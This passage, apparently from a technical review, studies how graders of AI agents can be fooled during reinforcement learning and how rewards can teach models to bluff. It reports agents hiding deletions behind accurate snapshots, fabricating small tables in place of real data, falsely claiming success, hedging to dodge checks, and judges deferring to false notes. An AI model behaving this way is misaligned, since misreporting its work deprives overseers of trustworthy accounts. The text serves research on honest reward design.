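### Accurate snapshots that mislead

Suppose a user asks an agent to record a $50 lunch in an expense app, and the agent does so by overwriting an earlier entry. An accurate snapshot of the new entry proves that the lunch is there, but it doesn't show the judge that another expense is gone. Under SmartSnap's rule, the judge assumes that anything not shown didn't happen. This prevents the agent from getting credit for unproven steps, but it also helps the agent hide damage, because the judge assumes that a deletion missing from the evidence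 didn't happen either.

A snapshot can also be out of date. An agent that has to turn off Wi-Fi might do so, turn it back on to load a page, and then submit a snapshot from when it was off. SmartSnap's judge must rely on the later of two conflicting snapshots, but this helps only if the agent submits both. The training software could fix this with little extra work by adding the final state to the evidence, along with a list of every call after the snapshot that might have changed the state.

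*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how real but partial evidence can mislead a judge. An agent that had to analyze a database of about 300,000 employees made up 12-row tables and analyzed those instead. The same judge assessed this work twice, with tools to query the database. Both times it inspected the agent's output and found the tables well built. In one run it also counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. In the other it checked only the 12-row tables and rated the work 95% complete.

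### Whether access to the workspace protects a judge

The judge that stopped early had received a note falsely saying that an expert had found the work complete. The note was part of an experiment by Brown and colleagues, who gave four judges the full trajectory and tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge assessed every attempt three times without a note and three times with a note that contradicted its usual verdict.

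The note overturned 38% of Claude Opus 4.7's correct verdicts, 28% of GPT-OSS-120B's, 24% of Qwen3-235B's and 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The two Claude judges usually did the checks and reached the right conclusion before they deferred to the note. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had been copied correctly, then wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment" and marked the attempt as failed.

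These notes came from a supposed outside expert, so the experiment doesn't show that a judge would defer to the agent's own account in the same way. The false notes claiming success are the closer comparison, because an agent usually argues that it succeeded. They were less effective than false notes claiming failure on four of the five datasets, but they still overturned between 5% and 36% of correct verdicts, depending on the dataset.

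The note's position also affected the judge. Brown and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.6 to mark which kinds of error a failed attempt contained. When a false note in the judge's instructions said that every kind was present, the judge added 77% of the kinds it had previously left unmarked. It added 43% when the same note appeared as a message from the agent at the end of the trajectory. Text inside the trajectory can sway a judge, though this message cited an expert and alleged errors instead of claiming success.

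Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, directly tested how an agent's closing message affected judges that couldn't open the workspace. Three judges assessed code changes from 21 coding agents, with and without the message. Adding it changed the share of failed patches they accepted by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points, none distinguishable from zero. The 95% intervals rule out average increases of more than about 3.5 points.

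By contrast, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that rewriting an agent's reasoning, with its actions unchanged, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. The two results are compatible because Li used ordinary closing messages that weren't written to fool the judge. Reinforcement learning against a judge would reward messages that fool it, so Li's null result is weak reassurance for training.

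None of these experiments tests a judge that has workspace access and also reads a persuasive false report from the agent. Until somebody runs that test, the grader should establish the facts before it reads the report. A warning in the prompt also helps, but less reliably. In Brown and colleagues' tests, telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%.

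### Claims that the grader shouldn't re-execute

A grader can usually rerun a test without harm, but resending an email gives the recipient a second copy, and repeating a payment charges the customer twice. To check a claim that the agent sent an email or made a payment, the grader should look for the effect of the action instead of repeating it. In training, that could mean reading the outbox of a test mail server or the ledger of a simulated bank. If the agent used a real service, the grader may have to rely on a record made when the action happened, such as a signed log.

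VeriCUA's web Probe has instructions never to create, edit, delete, send, submit or purchase anything. A model can break an instruction, so an account with read-only access would be safer.

A grader can change the evidence by inspecting it. Opening an unread email marks it as read, so a grader that then checks whether the agent left the email unread will get the wrong answer. A similar problem arises on every attempt in VeriCUA. The Probe's actions alter the desktop, and replaying the agent's actions may not recreate it, since identical screens can hide different unsaved edits. So during training, the Judge gets one verification attempt per final state, and the official grader records its result before the Probe acts. A trainer should likewise save every log and snapshot before the grader starts to explore.

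Outside data may also change before the grader checks a claim. If an agent reports at 10:00 that the cheapest flight costs $240, and the price is $265 at noon, repeating the search at noon would contradict a true claim. The grader needs the response the agent originally received. VeriCUA's OSWorld tests avoid this problem by leaving out tasks that need network access, and all three of its benchmarks include only attempts whose outcome stayed the same in six replays. VeriCUA's agreement rates are therefore a poor guide to tasks where the data keeps changing.

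### Re-executing a random sample

Even when re-execution is safe, it can be too slow to apply to every claim. The agent trained with VeriCUA made eight attempts at each of eight tasks per batch. If each of these 64 attempts ended in a report with five claims, and each claim took 30 seconds to re-execute, checking them all would take 160 minutes of machine time, and checking a random tenth would take 16 minutes.

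A smaller sample needs a larger penalty. Let g be the reward that an agent gains from a false claim nobody catches, p the share of claims the grader re-executes, and P the penalty for a claim it refutes. A refuted claim also loses g. If re-execution always exposes a false claim, lying doesn't pay on average when

P > g × (1 − p) / p

In SmartSnap, a false claim of success that fools the judge gains 0.8. With that value of g, the trade-off looks like this:

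| Share re-executed | Claims per batch | Machine time | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 320 | 160 minutes | 0 |
| 50% | 160 | 80 minutes | 0.8 |
| 25% | 80 | 40 minutes | 2.4 |
| 10% | 32 | 16 minutes | 7.2 |
| 5% | 16 | 8 minutes | 15.2 |

If re-execution exposes only some false claims, p must be multiplied by the share it exposes. At a 10% sample and an 80% detection rate, the penalty must exceed 9.2. The grader also has to draw the sample after the agent submits its report, so the agent can't tell which claims are safe to falsify. Reports with many false claims are easier to catch, since a 10% sample includes at least one of six false claims 47% of the time.

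With a penalty as large as 7.2, a single false mismatch would take more reward from an honest agent than it could earn from seven completed tasks. Honest agents would lose no more on average than with frequent checks and small penalties, but the loss would fall on the few reports that are wrongly flagged. The grader should therefore repeat the check before it applies such a penalty, and apply no penalty if the reruns disagree.

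A worse problem arises if the trainer uses GRPO and divides by the group's standard deviation, as SmartSnap does. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail. Seven agents admit it and get 0.2, while one falsely claims success and gets 1. The false claim's advantage is +2.65. If the grader catches it, the advantage is −2.65 regardless of the size of the penalty, as with λ earlier. If the grader checks 10% of claims, the average advantage of lying is about +2.1. The grader would have to check more than half the claims to make the average negative.

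Leaving out the division restores the calculation in the table. The trainer could also check every claim that takes little work to verify, such as whether a file exists, and sample only the claims that take a lot.

Random checks also help measure how well a judge works as the agent changes. Across 35 coding-agent submissions, Li found that judges accepted failed patches more often when the patches came from more capable agents. After accounting for the tasks, the acceptance rate was 21–26 percentage points higher for the stronger half than for the weaker half. Correcting a judge's scores with error rates from an older agent version raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li studied finished agents, not successive stages of one training run. But a judge that was accurate on an agent's early attempts may be too lenient on its later ones, so a trainer has the same reason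 to keep drawing new samples as training proceeds.

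## False penalties from flaky tests and changing environments

A grader that reruns an agent's tests can get different results and wrongly flag a truthful report as a mismatch. One common cause is a flaky test, which can pass on one run and fail on the next without any change to the test or the code. The environment can also change between the agent's run and the grader's.

### Why two honest observations can disagree

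Timing and network services cause many of these disagreements. Poolside found examples of both in the benchmarks it used to evaluate its models. One task deadlocked because a thread got too little processor time in Poolside's sandbox. Eight tasks on the Python library `requests` contact the website httpbin.org, which can return errors under heavy load. Changes to the packages a task downloads can also break tests that used to pass.

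A program that makes random choices can give a different result on each run unless someone fixes its random seed, the number that determines those choices. Language models' outputs also vary between runs. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If an agent builds another agent, tests it once and correctly reports a score of 70%, the grader may measure 66%.

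A cache can suit one correct solution and break another. Some graders work offline and store only the packages that the reference solution needs. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, rebuilt such a cache for 11 tasks. The reference solution passed on all of them, but 6 of 15 other solutions that the benchmark had accepted failed. All six passed once the grader also had the packages they used. (Ding and colleagues chose tasks where this was likely to happen, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.)

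Later edits, like the tidying in the date-parser example, can also make the results differ.

### How often results change

Ding and colleagues also reran 1,929 evaluations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code. Each evaluation tested one version of the agent on one SWE-bench Verified task. They reran each evaluation three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. Only two evaluations gave inconsistent verdicts across the four-processor runs, but 23 (1.19%) gave a different verdict from the archived one in all six reruns.

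Nine of the 23 disagreements were on tasks whose tests fetch a web page, which the offline rerun couldn't reach. Seven followed a change to the benchmark's list of required tests. The other seven, all on one task, had no known cause and disappeared on a second machine. In a follow-up, rebuilding the software images changed 16 verdicts (0.83%). Lasting differences between environments were therefore much more common than random variation, and repeating the tests on the same machine would have reproduced all 23 disagreements.

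Training tasks can be less stable than those in SWE-bench Verified, which is a curated benchmark. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran each candidate training task three times and kept only those with consistent results. This removed 6.8% of the tasks from SWE-Gym.

Resource limits can also cause false penalties. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that the infrastructure error rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 fell from 5.8% under strict limits to 2.1% with three times the resources and 0.5% with no cap.

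### Rerunning 200 tests

Even very rare random failures add up across a large test suite. Suppose an agent truthfully reports that all 200 tests passed, and each test fails at random once in 1,000 runs. The chance that all 200 pass again is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so a single rerun contradicts the true claim about 18% of the time.

If the grader penalizes the agent only when three independent reruns all fail, the chance of a false mismatch falls to 0.18³, or about 0.6%. Requiring the same test to fail in all three reruns lowers that chance further, to about 200 × 0.001³, or one in five million, for a suite of 200 tests. A test that the agent's code breaks will usually fail every time, so this rule still catches most real failures.

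These figures assume that failures are independent, but failures often share a cause. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 10,000 runs of the test suites of 24 Java projects and found 810 flaky tests. Of these, 75% belonged to groups that tended to fail in the same runs, with an average of 13.5 tests per group. Network problems were a cause in 25 of the 45 groups, and unreliable outside services or packages in 14. In one project, two login tests failed in the same 8 of 10,000 runs because of a refused connection.

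When tests fail together, fewer runs contain a failure. If all 200 tests depended on one server and failed together once in 1,000 runs, a single rerun would contradict a true claim only 0.1% of the time.

Three failures in a row are more likely when reruns are correlated, because a server that is down for the first rerun may still be down for the third. Suppose a quarter of the 18% comes from outages that last through all three reruns, and the rest is independent. The chance of three failures is then about 4.8%, eight times the figure for independent reruns. Requiring the same test to fail each time doesn't help much, since an outage can break the same test every time.

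### Why most penalties can fall on true claims

Even a detector with a low error rate can produce mostly false penalties when false claims are rare. FaithDetector caught 87% of false claims and wrongly flagged 2.2% of true ones. If those rates stayed the same while training made the agent more honest, the results for every 10,000 claims would be:

| Share of claims that are false | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Share of penalties on true claims |
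|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,740 | 179 | 9% |
| 5% | 435 | 213 | 33% |
| 1% | 87 | 222 | 72% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 224 | 96% |

(The table uses the unrounded error rates.)

Once fewer than about 2.5% of claims are false, most penalties fall on true ones. The detector may also get worse, because the false claims that survive training will tend to be the ones it misses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

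A second detector would help if its errors were independent of the first's. If 1% of claims were false and the trainer penalized only claims that both detectors flagged, about 6% of penalties would fall on true claims. But language models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. Checking different evidence, such as the files in the agent's container, is a better way to confirm a flag.

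### What noisy rewards do to learning

Lying does not become worthwhile just because most penalties fall on true claims. With a penalty of λ for each flagged claim, the agent loses an average of 0.87λ per false claim and 0.022λ per true claim, however rare false claims are.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a similar difference, called J, to predict how verifier errors affect reinforcement learning. J is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If an unflagged claim counts as accepted, J for FaithDetector is 0.978 − 0.13, or about 0.85. The theory predicts that random errors mainly slow learning when J is above 0, that the model learns nothing useful when J is 0, and that it learns the wrong behavior when J is below 0.

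In some experiments, models tolerate random reward errors surprisingly well. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were flipped. In another study, with a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending heavily on the model.

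Errors that affect a whole group of attempts can also do less harm than errors in individual rewards. Flipping the rewards of up to 15% of groups lowered one model's score by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. With GRPO, an error that lowers every reward in a group equally cancels out.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that random flips are a poor model of real verifiers, which usually make the same mistake every time. In its experiments, performance fell steadily as the model's own wrong answers made up more of the reference answers. The argument also applies to environment errors, since a grader that never has network access will reject every true claim about a test that needs it.

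Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how errors made when checking agents affect training. Most existing experiments use mathematics problems, where a wrong rejection reduces the model's reward but the model still has to answer. An agent writing a work report can instead leave out a claim that might be wrongly rejected.

### Hedging and silence

Suppose an agent repairs the date parser in all four attempts at a task. In three it truthfully reports that all tests pass, and in the fourth it says only that it edited the parser. The grader scores the repairs correctly, but a network outage then makes its rerun contradict the three claims. With λ at 0.2, the results are:

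| Report | Reward | Advantage | Advantage after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" (three attempts) | 0.8 | −0.05 | −0.58 |
| "I edited the parser" (one attempt) | 1.0 | +0.15 | +1.73 |

Training now favors the less informative report. The outage affects all four attempts, but only those that made the claim lose reward, so the error doesn't cancel out. Without the outage, all four rewards would be 1 and the agent would learn nothing from the group, so the group's entire training signal comes from the error.

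The agent could also learn to hedge, for example by writing "the tests should pass", which no record contradicts. If most false mismatches involve network tests, it might hedge only about those. A qualified claim such as "All 48 tests passed when I ran them, before I tidied the code" is more useful than "all tests pass", but a grader that relies on reruns can penalize both, while "the tests should pass" gets no penalty.

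No published experiment measures whether false mismatches make agents hedge. The closest evidence in Gupta and Joshi's review comes from models that changed their answers to suit a faulty verifier. One model learned to answer in Chinese when the verifier wrongly rejected answers in English. Models can therefore learn to avoid a consistent false rejection, and leaving out a claim is easier than switching languages.

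### Remedies and their costs

The best way to avoid false penalties for claims about a past run is to check that run's log. If the complete output shows 48 passes, "all 48 tests passed when I ran them" is true even if one fails later. Checking the log takes almost no computing time and avoids errors from outages and flaky tests. But it lets an agent rerun a flaky test until it passes and report only the pass. A test that fails half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three tries. The checker should therefore read the logs of every run on the final version of the code, and the trainer could require agents to report how many runs failed.

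Checking claims about what the code does now may still require a new run. Pinning the environment, which means holding constant everything that could affect the result, makes that run more reliable. The grader can use a copy of the agent's container with the same packages, resource limits and random seeds. For its evaluations, Poolside stored packages locally and used a local server to handle requests to httpbin.org. In version 4.0, Terminal-Bench sets each task's time, processor and memory limits after trial runs with ample resources.

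Pinning takes work on every task, and the cache study shows how it can make the grader reject correct solutions. The grader therefore needs both the packages the agent chose and those in the reference solution. It should also save the software image the agent used, because rebuilding the image can change verdicts.

Checking takes fewer runs if the grader reruns the tests only after a failure and stops at the first pass. In the example with 200 tests, checking an honest claim would take about 1.2 runs on average instead of 3. At least one rerun should be on another machine and after a delay, so that a local fault or short outage doesn't affect every run.

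The grader can also run the reference solution at the same time as the agent's. If both fail in the same way, the environment probably caused the failure. In one of Ding and colleagues' tests, the reference solution intermittently crashed in the same way as two other solutions.

Rerunning tests can make the grader miss real errors. Suppose an agent claims a complete repair, but its patch introduces a timing bug that makes a test fail half the time. If the grader penalizes the claim only when three reruns all fail, it will penalize this false claim 12.5% of the time.

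Trainers can also find unstable tests before training and quarantine them so they no longer trigger penalties. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) builds each environment three times, runs the reference solution three times and keeps only tasks with identical results. This is a sensible minimum, but it can miss infrequent failures. A suite that fails on 18% of runs has a 55% chance of passing three times in a row.

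If a test fails once in 1,000 runs, a trainer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail. At 30 seconds per run, that takes 25 hours. The trainer should run the test on the same kind of machine used for grading the agent, because flakiness can depend on the hardware. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 known flaky tests on new hardware, and 61 passed every time in up to 100 runs.

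Predicting flakiness from the code alone is not yet a good substitute. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) found that a detector's F1 score fell from 0.746 to 0.035 on projects that were not in its training data.

Quarantine also reduces coverage, because claims that depend on the quarantined tests become undetermined. A narrow exception preserves more coverage. For one Django task, for example, Poolside ignores a known database error only if it matches the error seen with the reference solution and nothing else fails.

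When the evidence still conflicts, the grader should mark the claim as undetermined and apply no mismatch penalty. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a similar rule for task rewards that tracks missing grading files, execution failures and unreadable grader output separately from real failures.

This leniency could let an agent avoid a penalty for a false claim by crashing the test runner, or by writing a test that passes only some of the time, so that the claim can't be checked. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found that agents already write flaky tests, often through careless use of files and functions with unpredictable results. A trainer can limit this by excusing only failures that also occur with the reference solution or that come from tests that were unstable before the agent started work.

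Leniency can also slow learning. Gupta and Joshi describe a code-generation experiment with two sets of reward errors, both with a J of 0.3. The model scored 14.6 when most errors accepted wrong programs, 16.0 when most rejected correct ones, and 20.8 without errors. This is a reason not to excuse too much, but the model in that experiment couldn't avoid a wrong rejection by saying less. An agent facing a mismatch penalty can, so it is safer to miss some false claims than to teach an honest agent to stop reporting its test results.

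## When a reward pays for claims it cannot check

A claim that the grader marks as undetermined carries no penalty, and if it is a claim of success, it may earn the full reward. Tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so a grader that relies on tests also rewards the claim "this program is correct" whenever the tests miss a bug. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out how large the reward for the honest alternative must be to keep the model from learning to make such claims. They tested the answer on logic puzzles, code and grade-school mathematics.

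### A sure reward or a gamble

In the code task, the model is given a short Python function and its specification. It earns b for answering that the function is correct, whether or not this is true. It can instead answer that the function is buggy and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. This answer earns r if a checker confirms the failure and nothing otherwise. The checker runs the function and a reference solution on the input and compares the results.

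One function should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, but it multiplies the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. If the first term is 1, the step is 2 and n is 5, it returns 7 instead of 9, so this input is a valid counterexample. Before reinforcement learning, the model's default answer was that the function is correct, although three of eight random samples gave a valid counterexample.

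Bottman and Oblomkov call it a bluff when the model says that a buggy program is correct. They measure honesty as the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy. Half of the programs in the task are buggy, and hidden tests could expose all of them. The researchers deliberately leave those tests out of the reward, so each buggy program stands in for one whose bug the available tests miss.

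### The simple threshold

Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that the checker accepts. On a buggy program, a bluff always earns b, while an attempt at a counterexample earns pr on average. GRPO, which scores each answer against its group's average, therefore favors attempts when

pr / b > 1

If k of the n answers in a group are bluffs and the rest are attempts, the expected advantage is (n − k)/n × (b − pr) for each bluff and k/n × (pr − b) for each attempt. The two advantages always have opposite signs, and the mix of answers affects only their size.

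For a Qwen coding model with 3 billion parameters, p was 0.735 before reinforcement learning, so r must exceed b/0.735, or about 1.36b. Bottman and Oblomkov set b at 0.3, which puts the threshold at about 0.41. In a group with three bluffs and five attempts, the expected advantages are:

| r | pr/b | Average reward for an attempt | Advantage of a bluff | Advantage of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
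| 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.22 | +0.050 | −0.030 |
| 0.51 | 1.25 | 0.375 | −0.047 | +0.028 |

The first row shows that paying the same for both verdicts isn't enough. The model sometimes fails to find a working counterexample, so it earns more by bluffing.

This calculation assumes that the trainer doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that with this division, the threshold for one of their models would fall to about r = b. If every attempt in a group succeeds and r is only slightly above b, the rewards hardly differ, and dividing by their small spread magnifies the attempts' advantages. Bottman and Oblomkov haven't tested this in training.

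### How correct programs change the threshold

The model also trains on correct programs, where "correct" is the right answer. Each time training reinforces that answer on a correct program, the model becomes more likely to give it on buggy ones too. The fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty takes this into account:

p̃r / b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b)

- **p̃** is the model's success rate with counterexamples, weighted toward the buggy programs on which it still gives both verdicts.
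- **W_t** measures how undecided the model is across the buggy programs. A program adds ¼ if the model is equally likely to give either verdict and 0 if it always gives the same one.
- **W_o** is the same measure for the correct programs.
- **c** is how much more the right verdict pays than the wrong one on a correct program. In the code task, c equals b.
- **s** is how far an update on a correct program moves the model's verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. It is 0 if the two kinds of program don't affect each other and 1 if the model treats them alike.

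κ measures how strongly correct programs push the model toward saying "correct". For the Qwen coder, s was 0.89 and W_o/W_t was 1.04, which gives a κ of about 0.92. Its p̃ was 0.67, so r would have to exceed about 2.9b for honesty to rise from the first step, more than twice the simple threshold of 1.36b.

But κ shrinks during training. Once the model reliably calls correct programs correct, all its verdicts within a group on such a program agree, and the group no longer shifts the verdict in either direction. The fuller condition therefore determines how a run starts, but where it ends depends on the simple threshold, evaluated at the model's current success rate. Both are approximations, and the fuller condition describes only one small step and uses an average in place of each program's separate effect on every other program.

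### Testing the threshold in seven conditions

Most of the experiments use Datalog, a simple logic language. The model sees some facts and rules and has to say whether a goal follows from them. It should support a "yes" with a proof and a "no" with a list of everything that does follow. A checker checks that the list is complete and doesn't contain the goal. A valid proof earns 1, a valid list earns r, and an invalid list earns nothing. A "yes" without a valid proof still earns b, here 0.6, so it plays the role of the uncheckable claim "correct".

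Both verdicts in Datalog can come with a proof, so a trainer could reward only proved answers. Runs with that reward stayed 90–99.5% honest throughout. It is clearly the better reward where the grader can check both verdicts. Bottman and Oblomkov also used these runs to prepare "sharpened" models, which start the main experiment with a higher p.

The third task tests abstention on grade-school mathematics. It uses the reward from *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025), which is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three doesn't change the advantages, and it makes a wrong answer worth 0, a correct answer worth r = 1 + λ and "I don't know", which is the sure reward here, worth b = λ. The threshold is therefore at λ = p/(1 − p). In this task, a model has collapsed when it says "I don't know" to questions it could answer.

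A run counts as surviving if honesty is at least 60% at the end, and as collapsed if it is 20% or less. In the mathematics task, the same cutoffs apply to the share of problems the model answers. The table gives the ratio closest to the threshold at which every run collapsed and the closest at which every run survived, with the number of seeds (separate runs that differ in their random choices) in parentheses.

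| Task and starting model | p | Every run collapsed at pr/b = | Every run survived at pr/b = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.77 | 0.80 (2) | 0.95 (4) |
| The same model, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 (1) | 1.10 (1) |
| Datalog, three-level proofs, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.80 (1) | 1.07 (2) |
| The same model, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 (3) |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 (1) | 2.00 (1) |
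| Code, Phi-3.5-mini 3.8B | 0.708 | 0.95 (1) | 2.00 (1) |
| Abstention, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 (2) | 0.94 (1) |

No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. This is good support for a rule with no fitted constants, but it doesn't locate the threshold precisely, especially on code, where no run had a ratio between 0.95 and 2.00 and each ratio has a single seed.

In the abstention runs, the predicted threshold for collapse was a penalty of 2.34. At a quarter of that penalty, the model said "I don't know" on 1–3% of the test problems. At four times the threshold, it did so on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

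In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse in a maze. A small network could earn 1 for reaching the goal or a smaller, fixed reward for walking to a nearby safe square. When the fixed reward was 0.3 or more, a network trained with a standard method similar to GRPO learned to go only to the safe square. They prove that the updates shrink toward zero as one choice becomes nearly certain, which helps explain why a collapsed model rarely recovers. Their alternative objective keeps the updates from shrinking to zero. On AIME mathematics competition problems, it cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. They applied it to fallbacks they wanted the model to use, so it is unclear how well it would prevent bluffing.

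### Why some runs recover below the threshold

In two conditions, honesty recovered even though pr/b started slightly below 1, probably because p rises during training. A checker rewards only attempts that work, so the model learns to succeed more often. If pr/b passes 1 before the model stops trying, honesty recovers.

To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov trained some models with a random reward in place of the checker. Whenever a model claimed that the goal doesn't follow, it received r with a probability equal to its starting p, whether or not the claim was valid. The two rewards were equal on average at first, but the average random reward did not increase as the attempts improved.

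| Datalog runs | Honesty at the end, with the checker | Honesty at the end, with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level proofs, pr/b = 0.93 | 76%, 35% | 0% |
| Two-level proofs, pr/b = 0.95 | 85%, 68%, 78%, 83% | 0%, 1%, 0%, 0% |
| Three-level proofs, pr/b = 0.92 | 20%, 47%, 36% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Two-level proofs, pr/b = 1.07 | 94%, 96% | 87% |

(Each percentage is one seed.)

At 0.95, honesty in all four checked runs first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered. Their success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which brought the current ratio to about 1.07. In the training samples, choosing easier puzzles to attempt explained just 1 point of a 12-point gain in success rate.

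Bottman and Oblomkov also simulated this competition between better attempts and more frequent bluffs. Before they had the results for three-level proofs at 0.92, they recorded the simulation's predictions that each checked run had a 4–13% chance of recovering and that every lottery run would collapse. No checked run recovered fully, and every lottery run collapsed. But the runs fell further than predicted before they started to improve.

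A trainer shouldn't rely on this kind of recovery. At 0.93, two seeds that looked alike for the first 30 steps ended at 76% and 35% honest.

### The early dip

Above the simple threshold, honesty can fall before it rises because κ is still large early in training. With two-level proofs and a ratio of 1.07 or 1.25, honesty dropped from 99% to between 84% and 94% in the early evaluations, then recovered to 94–98%.

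The dip was much deeper on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the Qwen coder called buggy fell from 66% to 0% within 30 steps. It was still 1% at step 60, then rose to 39% by step 100. Phi's share fell from 65% to 7%, then rose to 49% by step 200. A trainer who stopped either run after 40 steps would have concluded that the reward taught the model to bluff.

Removing the correct programs from training should remove the dip, because κ is then zero. In the one run that tested this, the coder called 92% of buggy programs buggy after 10 steps, compared with 26% when training included correct programs. But it also stopped recognizing correct programs, and after 30 steps it called every program buggy.

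### Why paying more can make the model worse

The influence between correct and buggy programs also works in the other direction. If r is high enough, the push toward "buggy" on buggy programs outweighs the push toward "correct" on correct ones, and the model starts to report bugs that don't exist. Bottman and Oblomkov used each code model's gradients before training to estimate that this happens above a pr/b of about 2.2. They then trained both models at ratios above and below that value.

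| pr/b | Qwen coder: buggy programs called buggy | Qwen coder: correct programs called correct | Phi: buggy programs called buggy | Phi: correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

(These are results after 100 steps, except Phi's at 1.25, which come after 200.)

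A ratio of 3 scored best in the table for honesty on buggy programs, but it also led both models to call about half of the correct programs buggy. With equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, the coder's verdict was right 73% of the time before training. A ratio of 3 lowered this to 69%, and a ratio of 2, the best tested, raised it only to 76.5%.

The ceiling is barely above the ratio of about 2.1 that these models need to avoid the early dip, so only a narrow range of ratios makes honesty rise immediately without also producing false alarms. In Datalog the ceiling is higher, near 4 for two-level proofs, because a valid proof receives a reward greater than b, which strengthens the incentive to give the right answer.

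Larger models show related side effects, although none of these experiments tests the ceiling itself. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) trained models to repair buggy programs, rewarding them only for passing unit tests, and then asked them to fix programs that were already correct. After training, the share of these programs left alone fell from 31.1% to 26.9% for a 27-billion-parameter model and from 30.6% to 19.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model. *Euston* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge mathematical statements, and the share of true statements it called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%. The *Euston* result is weaker evidence, because the reward treated both verdicts equally and the original model had often run out of space before giving any verdict.

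Partial credit for a failed counterexample may also encourage false alarms. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to refute false theorems. One version earned credit only for a counterexample that refuted the theorem's conclusion, and another also earned credit for meeting some of the conditions. Each found valid counterexamples to half of the test theorems. But on true theorems, the first version recognized 65% as true and the second only 34%.

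### Paying generously, then cutting

The reward can cause false alarms if it is high and collapse if it is low. Bottman and Oblomkov propose starting with a high r/b, so that the model gets better at finding valid evidence and the early dip passes. The trainer then measures the model's new success rate and lowers r to a target value once the new rate multiplied by r/b exceeds 1.

They tested this on both Datalog tasks. With two-level proofs, they trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised its success rate from 0.77 to 0.87. They then cut the reward so that the ratio was 1.06 for the improved model; it would have been 0.95 for the original. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% for another 100 steps. The four models trained at the lower reward from the start all went through the deep fall described earlier and ended at 68–85%.

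With three-level proofs, the generous phase was sharpening, which rewarded only valid proofs and lists and raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. After the cut to r = 1.39b, the model's honesty stayed at or above 67% and ended at 78–82% in three seeds. When the original model was trained at r = 1.39b from the start, its honesty fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%.

These results are promising, but the models with a generous phase also trained for more steps, 360 instead of 160 for three-level proofs. The two-level result comes from one run, and the three seeds for three-level proofs all continue from the same sharpened model. Nobody has tried the schedule on code, where this form of sharpening isn't possible because nothing can certify that a program is correct. A trainer would have to use a ratio between 1 and the ceiling for the generous phase, and the models would go through the early dip during that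 phase.

The generous phase works better with a checker. When Bottman and Oblomkov used the lottery instead for that phase with two-level proofs, the model's success rate didn't improve. They switched to the checker at the cut, but honesty still fell to 29% before recovering to 83%.

### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that always answers "yes" might have lost the ability to tell which goals follow from the rules. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, before reinforcement learning to separate the two kinds of puzzle. They then applied the probe unchanged to the trained models.

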